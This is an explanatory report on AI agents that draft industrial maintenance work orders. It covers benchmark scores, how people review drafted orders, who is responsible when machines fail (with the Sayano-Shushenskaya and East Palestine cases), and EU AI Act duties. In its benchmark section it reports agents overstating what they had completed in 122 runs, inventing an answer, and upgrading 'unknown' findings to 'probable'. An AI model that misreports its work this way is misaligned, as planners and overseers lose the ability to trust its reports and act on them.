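Much of the recent work on drafting work orders uses AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in several steps by searching databases, running code and calling other programs. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), by Patel, Zhou and colleagues, describes IBM's public test of such agents. The test has 141 tasks based on four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre, with 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. Many factories have similar cooling equipment, but none of these data came from a factory.

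A coordinating agent divides each request among four specialised agents. One retrieves sensor readings, one links readings to possible failures, one makes forecasts and looks for anomalies, and one analyses past work orders and recommends new ones. If someone asks why a chiller is losing efficiency, the coordinating agent might get the temperatures from the sensor agent, use the failure-mode agent to identify which faults would produce them, and then have the work-order agent look for earlier repairs.

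Agents can introduce mistakes when they pass results to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on agent security, includes a full run of a task to identify which of a chiller's sensors could help detect an overheating compressor. The sensor agent found 12 sensors. The failure-mode agent's tool classed six as relevant, two as irrelevant and four as "unknown". The final answer described those four as having "uncertain but probable relevance". This change hardly matters in a list of sensors, but a similar one in a work order could lead a plant to stop a pump because of a guess.

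### Scores at launch and since

The launch paper tested seven models, with another language model judging whether they completed each task. Later studies changed the data or tools available to the agents:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 at launch, calling agents one at a time | 65% of 141 |
| GPT-4.1 at launch, planning the whole task first | 38% of 141 |
| GPT-4 writing queries to a structured database, May 2026 | 82–83% of 139 |
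| Hand-written rules with no language model, May 2026 | 99% of 139 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with extra knowledge tools, June 2026 | About 90% of 10 |

The two results from May come from *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026). The researchers reorganised the same information as a map of linked equipment, sensors and events, so that the model only had to write a query instead of counting and matching records itself. This suggests that poorly organised maintenance data held the agents back as much as poor reasoning did. The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules for these particular questions, and 53 of the 139 answers didn't come from a database query. The only two failures were on grouping work orders.

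*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), by Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, includes the June result and brings together 14 studies that extend the test. The extra tools raised accuracy, which had been between 50% and 68%, but each answer took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds or less, a delay that matters little for a repair due next week.

Work orders were the weakest area for the smaller models at launch. One completed two of the 36 work-order tasks and another completed seven, although both did well on sensor questions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later competition, in which the three hardest tasks in both rounds also concerned work orders. Teams' scores for carrying out public tasks didn't predict their scores on hidden ones. This is weak evidence, because only 13 teams had both scores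 and all had to use an older model, but it is a reason for plants to test an agent on their own closed work orders before trusting a published score.

All these scores probably understate what the best current models can do. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) used a different test, made up of office tasks, and found that the best agent's completion rate rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% in 2026.

However, a higher completion rate isn't always what a plant needs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that at least 29 of the 141 tasks can't be completed as written, usually because the data don't exist, and excluded them from its main results to reduce noise. One is to forecast a chiller's energy use for a week when the chiller appears to have been off. According to the launch paper, the right answer is that there isn't enough data. The tasks that can't be completed may be the most useful ones in the test for a planner,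 because an agent that invents a forecast could also invent a reason for a repair. In 881 runs, the launch paper recorded 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed.

### What runs in plants and what is still a design

IBM's Condition Insight already runs on production data. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes it as an early-access feature of maintenance software. The feature summarises a machine's condition from work orders, equipment records and health indicators, flags missing data, and recommends actions in order of priority, but people still decide what to do.

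*Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that tighter instructions to the model raised the agreement between Condition Insight's classifications and those of a separate set of rules from 68% to 91%. This agreement is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the machines were in the stated condition or that fewer of them broke down.

A more ambitious IBM system is still closer to a design than to a deployed system. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent that analyses alerts and past work orders and recommends new orders. The paper outlines an online version that would do this continuously, but its evidence comes from 36 test requests about chillers. Without extra rounds of correction, the agent completed 72% of them with a small IBM model and 56% with a larger one from Mistral.

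Most of the failures were programming errors, such as broken code or badly formatted output, which are inconvenient but easy to notice. The agent failed in a more worrying way when the researchers removed the ready-made analysis functions and had it write its own. It could still filter and summarise work orders, but it failed to predict future ones, and when given step-by-step guidance, it invented an answer. A plant should therefore have the agent call a tested forecasting function instead of writing one.

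That advice may soon be out of date, because stronger agents can now build prediction models themselves. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents two hours to build a model from each of 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, engines and trucks, then tested the models on machines or operating conditions the agents hadn't seen. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, reduced error by an average of 43% relative to a simple baseline and beat most of the published methods it was compared with. But nearly one run in ten produced a model worse than the baseline. A planner who sees only the work order can't tell whether a good or bad model produced it, so an engineer has to test each new model before it can generate orders.

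### Eighty drafted orders in one shift

Whether a person's approval makes the decision safe depends on how many orders there are and what the person can check, so the common reassurance that a person approves every order is not enough on its own.

If a planner receives 80 drafted orders in an eight-hour shift and spends six hours on parts, schedules and phone calls, two hours remain for the orders, or 90 seconds each. That is enough time to notice a duplicate job or a missing part, but not to ask the operator about a strange noise, let alone take a second vibration reading.

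If eight of the 80 orders are wrong, a planner who approves everything unread will be right 90% of the time. To let through only one wrong order per shift, the planner has to catch seven of the eight. If better software cuts the number of wrong orders to two, but the planner relaxes and catches only half of them, one wrong order still gets through each shift, and the plant is no safer for having paid for the software. Automation bias makes this a realistic risk, though how far a planner's attention would fall is unknown.

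Planners also can't catch a job that the software failed to draft just by approving the orders it did draft. If the software drafts 80 orders but omits one for a pump, nothing in those 80 shows the planner that the pump needs work.

The planner cannot catch many errors by reading only the agent's summary, which may overstate what the agent checked. A drafted order should link to the original readings and list the checks the agent ran, including any that failed.

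A factory can test how well a planner reviews work orders by planting errors. Once a shift, the software adds an order with a known mistake, such as a bearing that doesn't fit or a repair that a technician finished last week. If the planner approves the order, the software withdraws it before it reaches the crew. This test is more informative than the approval rate, which, like the rate of agreement with alerts, reveals little about the quality of review. It is also more informative than the time an order stays open on the screen, since the planner may be on the phone.

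Over 20 shifts, a planner who catches 90% of such errors has about a 99% chance of catching at least 15 of the 20, while one who catches half has about a 2% chance. The test can expose approval that is only a formality, but it can't separate a very good reviewer from a fairly good one. One planted error among 80 orders is also rare enough that the planner won't start looking for it in every order.

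The plant also has to count the correct orders that a planner rejects, because a planner who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Some of the errors should be detectable only by looking beyond the order, for example in the operator's shift notes. Planners should know that the tests exist, and managers should use poor results mainly to reduce the workload. If managers punish people for poor results, planners will learn to recognise the tests.

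*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) cites a recent review that found no reliable method for measuring mental workload across different workplaces. To keep planners from having too much to review, a plant can limit the number of orders per shift, which is cruder than measuring workload directly but can be done immediately.

### Jobs that need no approval

The easiest way to improve review is to drop it for orders where it achieves nothing. An inspection of the coolant pump costs 200 euros, while a day's delay after an alert adds about 1,000 euros in expected losses. Holding the order overnight for approval therefore costs far more than the planner could save by refusing the inspection. If 60 of the 80 drafts are for inspections like this and the software issues them without review, the planner has six minutes instead of 90 seconds for each of the other 20.

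The job has to cost little, even when it is the wrong job, and be easy to undo. Taking a vibration reading by hand qualifies. Ordering a standard bearing may qualify if the supplier accepts returns, but ordering a custom gearbox doesn't. Opening a pump is harder to classify because a technician can let in dirt or damage a seal while checking a healthy bearing.

A fault in the data could produce a hundred inspections overnight, each cheap and reasonable on its own but costly in total. The 100 pumps in the earlier example produce about six alerts a week, so the software might issue up to three inspections a day and hold any others for the planner.

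Routine work also suits automation because its instructions already exist. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) tested language models as agents for industrial automation. GPT-4o, now an old model, handled 100% of cases that followed standard procedures but only 41% of unexpected events. After further training it scored 100% overall, so engineers may be able to train a model to handle unusual events they can foresee.

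An agent may mistake an unusual case for a routine one. Fixed rules outside the agent should therefore limit which work orders it can issue without human approval. These rules should list the permitted machines and jobs and set a maximum cost, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them.

### Keeping the skill to object

A right to object is useful only to someone who can recognise a bad order. A technician who diagnoses four pumps a week gets about 200 chances a year to practise. If software takes over 19 of every 20, the technician is left with about ten, probably the hardest. New staff would be worse off, because they would never have learned on the easy ones. The operators in Herrmann's car plant raised a similar objection to having one supervisor for many stations.

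The agent tests above don't measure this loss, because they score the agent and not the people who work with it for years. How serious the loss is probably depends on what the plant automates. If software only writes and schedules the inspection, the planner loses more practice than the technician, who still goes to the pump, listens to it and decides what is wrong. If the order already names the fault and the part to replace, the technician stops diagnosing.

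One remedy is for the software to withhold its diagnosis on one order in ten until the technician has recorded their own. In the example, that adds nearly 20 diagnoses a year for each technician. It also gives the plant an independent opinion to compare with the software's, which it can't get when technicians see the software's answer first. The inspection then shows which diagnosis was right. If technicians' diagnoses get worse from year to year, the plant should give them more of the diagnostic work back before relying on them to object to the software's decisions.

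## Who answers for the decision

When a coolant pump fails after an alert, or a technician is hurt while replacing a healthy bearing, people at the plant will want to know who was responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. For example, a planner whose name is on the work order may be blamed for a failure they neither caused nor could have prevented.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

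Suppose a contractor fitted the pump's bearing slightly out of line last spring. An alert arrives on Thursday, and the production manager presses the planner to leave the pump running until Saturday. The pump fails on Friday, and a customer's order is late.

| Meaning | Who it fits here |
|---|---|
| Causing the failure | The contractor, whose work wore out the bearing |
| Having the task of preventing it | The planner, who decides what to do about alerts |
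| Having to explain it | The planner and the production manager |
| Deserving blame | Mainly the production manager, if there was no good reason to wait |
| Owing compensation | The company, to the customer |

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several of these meanings in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the example of a sea captain who loses his ship. Each depends on different facts. The contractor caused the failure but deserves no blame if the plant supplied the wrong drawing. The company owes the customer money under the contract even if everyone at the plant acted sensibly.

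Accountability doesn't require blame. A planner may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, and the only consequence may be a change to the procedure. Explanations will get worse if people at the plant treat every request for one as an accusation.

### The argument from the power to override

Plants often reassure people about automated decisions by pointing out that somebody can always override the software. It seems to follow that this person is accountable for the result. The argument needs more premises than people usually state:

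1. The person had the authority to reject, delay or change the decision.
2. The person understood the warning.
3. The person had the time and means to act on it.
4. The person would not have been punished for acting.
5. Anyone who meets these four conditions answers for what they did or failed to do.

The fifth premise is hard to dispute, but the other four are claims about a particular person on a particular day, and any of them can be false.

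People can easily confuse the authority to stop a production line with the physical ability to stop it. An operator on the night shift can reach the stop button, but the plant may authorise only the production manager, who is asleep, to stop the line. A supplier's analyst may be the first to recognise a failing bearing but have no right to stop anything at the customer's site.

A planner can't properly understand an alert when its score of 0.95 means a 15% chance of failure, or when nobody has told them which faults the sensor can't detect. That is less of an excuse if the planner skipped the training or used the score for two years without asking what it means, because they are then partly to blame for not knowing.

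People may lack the time or means to act on a warning even when it is clear. The planner with 80 drafted orders had 90 seconds for each. A technician may know what is wrong with the pump but have no spare bearing.

The fourth premise probably fails more often than managers realise, because most justified inspections of the coolant pump find nothing wrong. If a manager counts each healthy bearing against the technician who opened the pump, a technician who responds properly to every alert will be marked down about 85% of the time. The chance that three such inspections in a row all find healthy bearings is 61%. The technician can learn to avoid inspections from this, even if nobody threatens them. Still, the risk of a poor review is a weak excuse for leaving a machine running when it could injure someone.

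When one of these conditions is missing, the person who could have overridden the decision deserves less blame, and whoever controlled that condition deserves more. That may be the manager who set the workload, if the planner had no time, or the manager who kept the record, if the technician feared that an override would be recorded against them. The planner should still explain what happened, and should have reported the lack of time before the pump failed.

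The argument also leaves out the people who never see the alert. The engineer who set the threshold and the manager who cut the maintenance crew can't override Thursday's decision, but they may have had more influence on it than the planner.

### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to answer for the harm they do. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour after it leaves the maker, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility won't cover them.

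For most maintenance models, people can be held accountable for decisions they couldn't individually predict. A reliability engineer can't say which pump will trigger the next alert, but can know from testing that the model misses about one failure in ten. A manager who approves the model on those terms has accepted some misses, and can be asked to defend that choice when one occurs. Accountability is harder to assign when a model keeps retraining itself on new data, because last year's tests may no longer describe it. The plant can still decide who approves each new version, or switch the retraining off.

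Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on the arrangements people choose, not on how complicated the technology is. Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can assign the tasks, the duty to explain and the duty to compensate, but it can't assign blame in the same way. If careful testing could not have revealed a fault in the model, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the failure, but the same is true of a hidden flaw in a steel shaft.

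In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that blame can fall on a person who had little control. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because the human operator takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. In her main cases, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

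Elish's point is a serious problem for the reply to Matthias, because assigning duties in advance can also easily create a crumple zone. A plant can close the responsibility gap on paper by writing the planner's name beside all 80 orders. But the planner can fairly be held responsible only if the plant also provides the authority, information, time and protection that the argument from override assumes.

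Two investigated failures, one at a Siberian power station and the other on an American railway, show how these ideas work in practice. Both involved ordinary sensors, fixed limits, and people who had to decide what the readings meant. Neither happened in a factory, and machine learning was not a deciding factor in either.

### The turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya

On 17 August 2009, the cover of turbine 2 at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant broke loose. Around 1,700 tonnes of machinery shot upwards, water flooded the turbine hall, and 75 people died.

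The turbine came back from scheduled repairs in March with a vibration of about 150 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) at its main bearing, just under the limit of 160. The vibration passed the limit in early July, kept rising, and reached 840 microns on the morning of the accident. *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (2021), by Fedorov and Petrenya, who sat on the official commissions, charts the rise against bands that range from good vibration to a zone in which operation is strictly forbidden.

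The turbine was also under automatic control that night. A fire at another power station had shifted the job of balancing the grid to Sayano-Shushenskaya, where turbine 2 was the first unit to adjust. Its output passed five times through a range in which turbines of this type shake badly, and the cover gave way during the sixth pass.

According to Water Power Magazine's summary of its report, the Russian safety regulator attributed the accident to heavy vibration combined with lax maintenance and inspection, which let the studs holding down the cover crack from fatigue. The regulator's head called the direct causes essentially technical but said negligence was a major factor (Claims Journal, 2009).

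Staff who see a reading far above the limit have to consider whether the instrument is wrong. Geophysicists from the Russian Academy of Sciences later criticised the whole monitoring system. Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* explains that the plant's meters recorded only the largest movement in each interval. The geophysicists compare this to recording an orchestra with a sound level meter. The plant's meters could register that a turbine was shaking but couldn't identify the source. This limitation is a good reason to doubt that staff could have diagnosed the fault from the readings, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the turbine was shaking.

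The damage to the studs supports the readings. Investigators recovered and examined 49 studs and found fatigue cracks in 41. Fedorov and Petrenya put the average cracked area at about 65% of the cross-section and conclude that the cracks had grown over time, with growth that corresponded to some extent to the vibration. Even if the staff had good grounds to distrust the sensor, they had about six weeks after the vibration passed the limit to check it with another instrument. Distrusting a sensor is a reason to take a second reading, and to stop the machine if nobody can take one safely.

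The engineer Frank Hamill disputes that vibration was the direct cause. He proposed in 2010 that the turbine's water gates closed too fast, so that the column of water below the turbine separated and then slammed back into it. In *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*, Hamill (2020) saw no reason to change that opinion. The geophysicists disagree because a nearby seismic station recorded no such blow, only small vibrations that began 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose. If Hamill is right, the vibration contributed less to the accident, but that would not excuse anyone who was supposed to investigate it and left the turbine running.

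In December 2014 a court convicted seven people of breaking safety rules in the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric plant accident. *In Khakassia sentence passed in Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP accident*, a statement by the Investigative Committee of Russia, lists the findings against each person. An earlier statement by the committee gives the job titles of the five below the chief engineer.

| Role at the plant | What the court found | Sentence |
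|---|---|---|
| Director | Did not ensure timely, good-quality repairs; approved an emergency plan that ignored flooding | 6 years |
| Chief engineer | Kept the turbine running although he knew its vibration was over the limit | 6 years |
| Deputy chief engineer, technical | Signed off the repair with the vibration marked "satisfactory"; did not ensure checks on the cover or tests for the cause | 5 years 9 months |
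| Deputy chief engineer, operations | Did not ensure checks on the cover or tests for the cause | 5½ years |
| Head of equipment monitoring | Ignored a steep rise in vibration | 4½ years, suspended |
| Lead monitoring engineer | Deliberately rated the vibration as better than it was | 4½ years, suspended |
| Head of the diagnostics laboratory | The same | Amnesty |

The investigators wrote these summaries and were impatient with the defence. In a later statement, the Investigative Committee of Russia complained that the defendants denied the evidence and kept contesting the verdict.

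The court found that the chief engineer had authority, knew about the vibration and had weeks to act, so the argument from override is strong in that case. It is weak against the people who were near the turbine that morning. The newspaper Izvestia reported that the director had left to meet guests, and that none of the workers present had the authority or the desire to decide what to do about the turbine. They also seemed used to the vibration.

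The sentences don't follow Elish's pattern closely, since the two most senior people at the plant received the heaviest ones and the monitoring staff avoided prison. But all seven defendants worked at the plant, even though the regulator's head had hinted in 2009 that high-level officials might face trial. The court's account includes little about whoever decided that a turbine with a known history of vibration should take the largest load swings.

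When the plant was rebuilt, engineers connected vibration monitoring directly to its protection system, with three redundant channels. Fedorov and Petrenya describe this as a first in world hydropower. Stopping a dangerous turbine therefore no longer depends on someone being willing to order it, though people still have to set the vibration limit and maintain the sensors.

### The overheated bearing at East Palestine

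On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing on its 23rd car overheated. Detectors beside the track had measured the bearing three times in the last 30 miles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives these readings in its reports on the accident:

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above outside air | What the railway's rules required |
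|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | Nothing |
| Salem | About 11 miles | 103°F | No stop |
| East Palestine | About 19 miles | 253°F | Stop and remove the car |

Norfolk Southern's rules required crews to stop and inspect a bearing that was 170°F (about 94°C) hotter than the outside air, and to remove the car from the train if the difference exceeded 200°F. Earlier readings were below these thresholds, so the crew received no warning about the bearing until the train reached East Palestine. The engineer was already slowing the train and braked harder when the alarm sounded, but the axle failed before the train could stop.

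The Salem reading produced an alert at a desk that monitored the detectors. According to PBS, one person was watching alerts from the whole Norfolk Southern network that night, working from home without formal breaks for meals or the bathroom. The analyst didn't see the Salem alert. Seeing it would have made no difference under the railway's rules, which didn't call for any action on a single elevated reading.

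The analyst assigned to watch for alerts missed one, but an analyst who saw it at once and followed the procedure would also have let the train continue. The crew had the authority to stop but got no warning in time. The people who had both time and authority were those who wrote the thresholds and the desk's procedures, long before the train left. The argument from override doesn't apply to them, because none of them could have overridden anything that evening.

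The NTSB identified the probable cause of the derailment as the failed bearing, which overheated until the axle separated. Its investigations don't assign fault or legal liability, so this finding doesn't clear the company or the analyst. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the analyst's working conditions "certainly not a way to run a railroad".

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, also gives the bearing as the probable cause in its *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024), but adds that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed. The case is stronger for the procedures than for the staffing. A second analyst working under the same rules would probably have done nothing either, unless one of the two had noticed that the reading had jumped by 65°F in 11 miles and decided to act on it anyway. Norfolk Southern has since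 put two people on the desk.

Choosing a better threshold is hard. After the derailment, the six biggest railways agreed to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the outside air, and to space their detectors 15 miles apart on average. Fortune (2024) points out that neither measure would seem to have changed the outcome. Norfolk Southern already used the 170°F threshold, and the gaps of 11 and 19 miles between its detectors already averaged 15. If the temperature rose evenly after Salem, the bearing passed the threshold about nine miles further on, ten miles before the next detector. Limiting the maximum gap rather than the average might have helped. A rule based on how fast a bearing heats up might also have helped, though it would stop more healthy trains. Heat also takes time to reach the surface, where a detector can measure it, so the bearing was probably hotter inside than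 any of the readings suggested.

No federal standard specified where detectors should go or when they should trigger an alarm, so the railways had decided this themselves. A factory that buys a prediction model is usually in the same position.

Compensation followed a separate path. In 2024 Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle claims by residents and businesses, without admitting fault.

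### Answering for a needless repair

Both investigations concerned warnings that nobody acted on in time. Nobody holds an inquiry when a technician replaces a healthy bearing, so the people who order needless repairs rarely have to explain them. This gives everyone involved a reason to prefer repairs, even where the risk doesn't justify them.

Repairs can do harm too. Technicians may have to open a pressurised line or work beside a shaft that somebody could restart by mistake. They may also let dirt into a new bearing or refit the shaft slightly out of line. The turbine at Sayano-Shushenskaya may be an example, since Izvestia reported that nobody had properly rebalanced it after welders repaired its blades that winter.

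Suppose that 2% of bearing replacements introduce a fault that later causes a 50,000-euro failure. That adds 1,000 euros to the expected cost of each 2,000-euro repair and raises the threshold for repairing the coolant pump from 4% to 6%. At 15%, the repair is still clearly worthwhile. On the newer pumps, though, 1,000 machine-weeks produce about 51 alerts, of which roughly one is true. Replacing the bearing after every alert would cause about one failure for each one it prevented, while exposing technicians to the risks of 51 repairs.

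The person who ordered the repair should have to justify it by the odds of failure and the costs at the time, whatever condition the old bearing turns out to be in. If a technician is hurt, the plant must separately explain how it prepared the job, because a reasonable decision to repair the pump doesn't excuse failing to disconnect the power first.

### A division of duties for one plant

A plant can settle most of this before the first alert arrives. The following division of responsibility would suit a medium-sized factory with the roles described earlier.

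| Duty | Owner | What the owner needs | What the owner may have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Plant manager, using the reliability engineer's calculation | Costs, miss rate and the crew's real capacity | Why the plant accepted this many misses and needless inspections |
| Limits on what software may do alone | Plant manager | A list of permitted jobs and a maximum cost | Why a job needed no approval |
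| Response to each alert | Planner, with a named deputy when off shift | The right to order an inspection without asking | What the plant decided by the deadline |
| Delay of a repair | Production manager if production asks for it, otherwise the planner | The risk over the period of the delay | Why waiting was worth that risk |
| Return to service | Reliability engineer | Readings from before and after the repair | Whether the repair left the machine in good condition |
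| Upkeep of the model | Reliability engineer | Inspection findings, and notice of any change by the supplier | Whether the model still worked as the plant assumed |
| Record | Quality manager | Entries that nobody can alter afterwards | Whether the record is complete |

The plant manager is responsible for the alert threshold because it determines how many breakdowns and wasted inspections the plant accepts, and only someone senior can provide the staff to act on the alerts. At East Palestine, a rule about thresholds and a decision about staffing both affected how one analyst handled alerts. A plant manager who lowers the threshold without adding inspection hours should expect to answer for the alerts that nobody checks.

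Requiring the production manager to sign for a maintenance delay makes the manager accountable for requesting it. At present, the manager can ask the planner to wait without leaving a record, and the planner's name goes on the decision. Signing is little burden for a manager who has a good reason for the delay. Neither the manager nor the planner should be able to exceed the plant's limit on the risk of injury.

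The quality manager keeps the record because they make none of the other decisions. The court found that monitoring staff at Sayano-Shushenskaya had rated the turbine's vibration as better than it was, and that the deputy chief engineer had passed it as satisfactory after the repair. A separate record-keeper can notice when a machine marked "satisfactory" has readings above its limit, but can't prevent every false entry. In a small plant without a quality manager, someone from accounts could check a few entries each month.

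Suppliers don't appear as owners, because a plant can't hand over its decision to keep a machine running. A supplier should still have to tell the plant when it changes the model, report known weaknesses, and explain a wrong prediction when asked. If the supplier runs the monitoring and sends only its conclusions, the reliability engineer needs enough of the readings to check those conclusions.

The plant should then test each name against the four conditions in the argument from override. One way is to ask what would happen if an ordinary alert came at three o'clock on Sunday morning. If the planner's deputy wouldn't answer the phone, couldn't read the alert or would have to wake the production manager for permission to send a technician, the plant should correct the table.

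Protection from punishment is the hardest condition to check, because people who fear their manager are unlikely to tell them. If the records show that the model sent dozens of serious alerts in a year and nobody stopped the line for an inspection, people may have learned not to. The plant manager can help by not counting justified stops against the production manager's weekly output figures, and by reviewing needless repairs and missed failures at the same meeting and by the same test.

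Plants may neglect this work because the technology takes up most of their attention. For *How industrial maintenance managers perceive socio-technical changes in leadership* (2023), Lundgren, Berlin and colleagues interviewed 20 Swedish maintenance managers, partly because so little research on digital maintenance had covered leadership. They cite an earlier Swedish interview study in which the expected difficulties for maintenance leaders were planning, culture and a lack of skills, not technology.

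When the coolant pump fails on Friday after a delay, this division of responsibility means that several people each give a short explanation, instead of one person taking the blame. The planner can show that the alert got a response on time, the production manager has to defend the delay, and the reliability engineer checks whether the stated 15% was accurate. If all three did their jobs properly, the failure was one that the plant's threshold allowed for, and the plant manager has to decide whether that threshold is still acceptable.

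## Legal duties of manufacturers, suppliers and employers

Courts and regulators decide who is liable when someone is injured, even if the plant has chosen which manager must explain a delayed repair. Suppose an operator at a German factory loads a metal press by hand. On a Wednesday in early December 2026, the maintenance software warns that the press's brake has a 15% chance of failing within a week. The production manager postpones the repair until Saturday. The brake fails on Friday, and the press crushes the operator's hand.

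The press maker, the software supplier and the factory may all have legal duties in this case. The factory's older duty to keep its equipment safe matters much more than the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

| EU law | Position on 5 December 2026 | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's duty to maintain work equipment | Applies | None scheduled |
| AI Act: supporting staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July | None scheduled |
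| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as managing workers | Not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in machinery and other regulated products | Not yet applicable | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery safety | Directive 2006/42/EC applies | Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it on 20 January 2027 |
| Product liability | National laws based on a 1985 directive apply | Directive 2024/2853 covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

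### When a maintenance model counts as high-risk

A model in a machine is high-risk under the AI Act only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale (third-party conformity assessment).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only efficiency, convenience or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

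A model that a supplier sells only to reduce downtime will therefore often fall outside the definition of a safety component. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists detecting worn parts whose failure could injure people as an example of a safety function. Advertising the press model as protection for operators could make it a safety component, whereas selling the same software to cut repair bills might not, so suppliers have a reason not to advertise safety benefits.

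The rule about dangerous failures limits this loophole. In the European Commission's draft, a missed detection can count as a failure, and leaving a machine in an unsafe state can count as endangerment. If the factory relies on the model to detect brake wear, a miss puts the operator at risk, whatever the brochure promised. But if a separate monitor stops the press when the brake weakens, the supplier can argue that a miss adds little risk.

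The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) accepts a similar argument for infrastructure. It does not class predictive maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines as high-risk, because other safeguards work without them. This is only an analogy for the press, since infrastructure has its own, narrower test. That test applies only to operators that a government has designated as critical, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out, and most factories have no such designation.

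Most factory models are probably not high-risk, because the machines they are used on don't need outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation lists the machines and components that do, and the list does not include ordinary pumps, motors and conveyors. It does include hand-loaded presses for cold metalworking if they exceed low limits on speed and travel. Makers of these presses can avoid an outside assessor by following official standards, but the Commission's view is that this option doesn't change the classification. The press model could therefore be high-risk, while the same model on a coolant pump almost certainly would not be.

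The list also includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is unsettled whether that covers a model that stops learning before sale.

These readings are provisional. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May, before the Omnibus changed the definition. No court has applied that definition to a maintenance model, and the high-risk rules that depend on it do not yet apply.

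### Why machinery now has its own route

The Omnibus also moved machinery into a category to which few of the AI Act's provisions apply. Even if the press model is high-risk, the Act's articles on human oversight and on organisations that use AI won't apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

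The new requirements must reflect the Act's rules in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. The Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry over Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Press makers should therefore have to design for human oversight from 2028, but the factory will have no matching duty under the AI Act to appoint competent people to carry it out. General safety law may still require the factory to do so, but it is less specific.

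In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to the change and argue that it leaves workers' protections unsettled until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why.

Rules specific to AI will apply to machinery about a year later than the August 2027 date in the original Act. Existing machinery and workplace law continues to apply in the meantime. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards requested for high-risk AI had been published by then.

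### Human oversight and the duties of users

Articles 14 and 26 could still apply to a maintenance system that also manages workers, or to some systems in critical infrastructure. The Omnibus postponed both articles for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but did not change their wording.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. An alert that shows an unexplained score of 0.95 when the risk is 15% would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

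Article 26 applies to the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A deployer must:

- follow the supplier's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the supplier if it may pose a risk
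- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

These duties match much of the argument from override in the previous section. Article 26 explicitly requires authority, the training it requires should provide understanding, and "support" may include enough time. If a planner has 90 seconds to review each drafted work order, a regulator could reasonably ask whether that is enough support. No court has ruled on how much time is enough. Article 26 also contains no protection from punishment, so a factory could comply with it while giving lower ratings to staff who stop the line.

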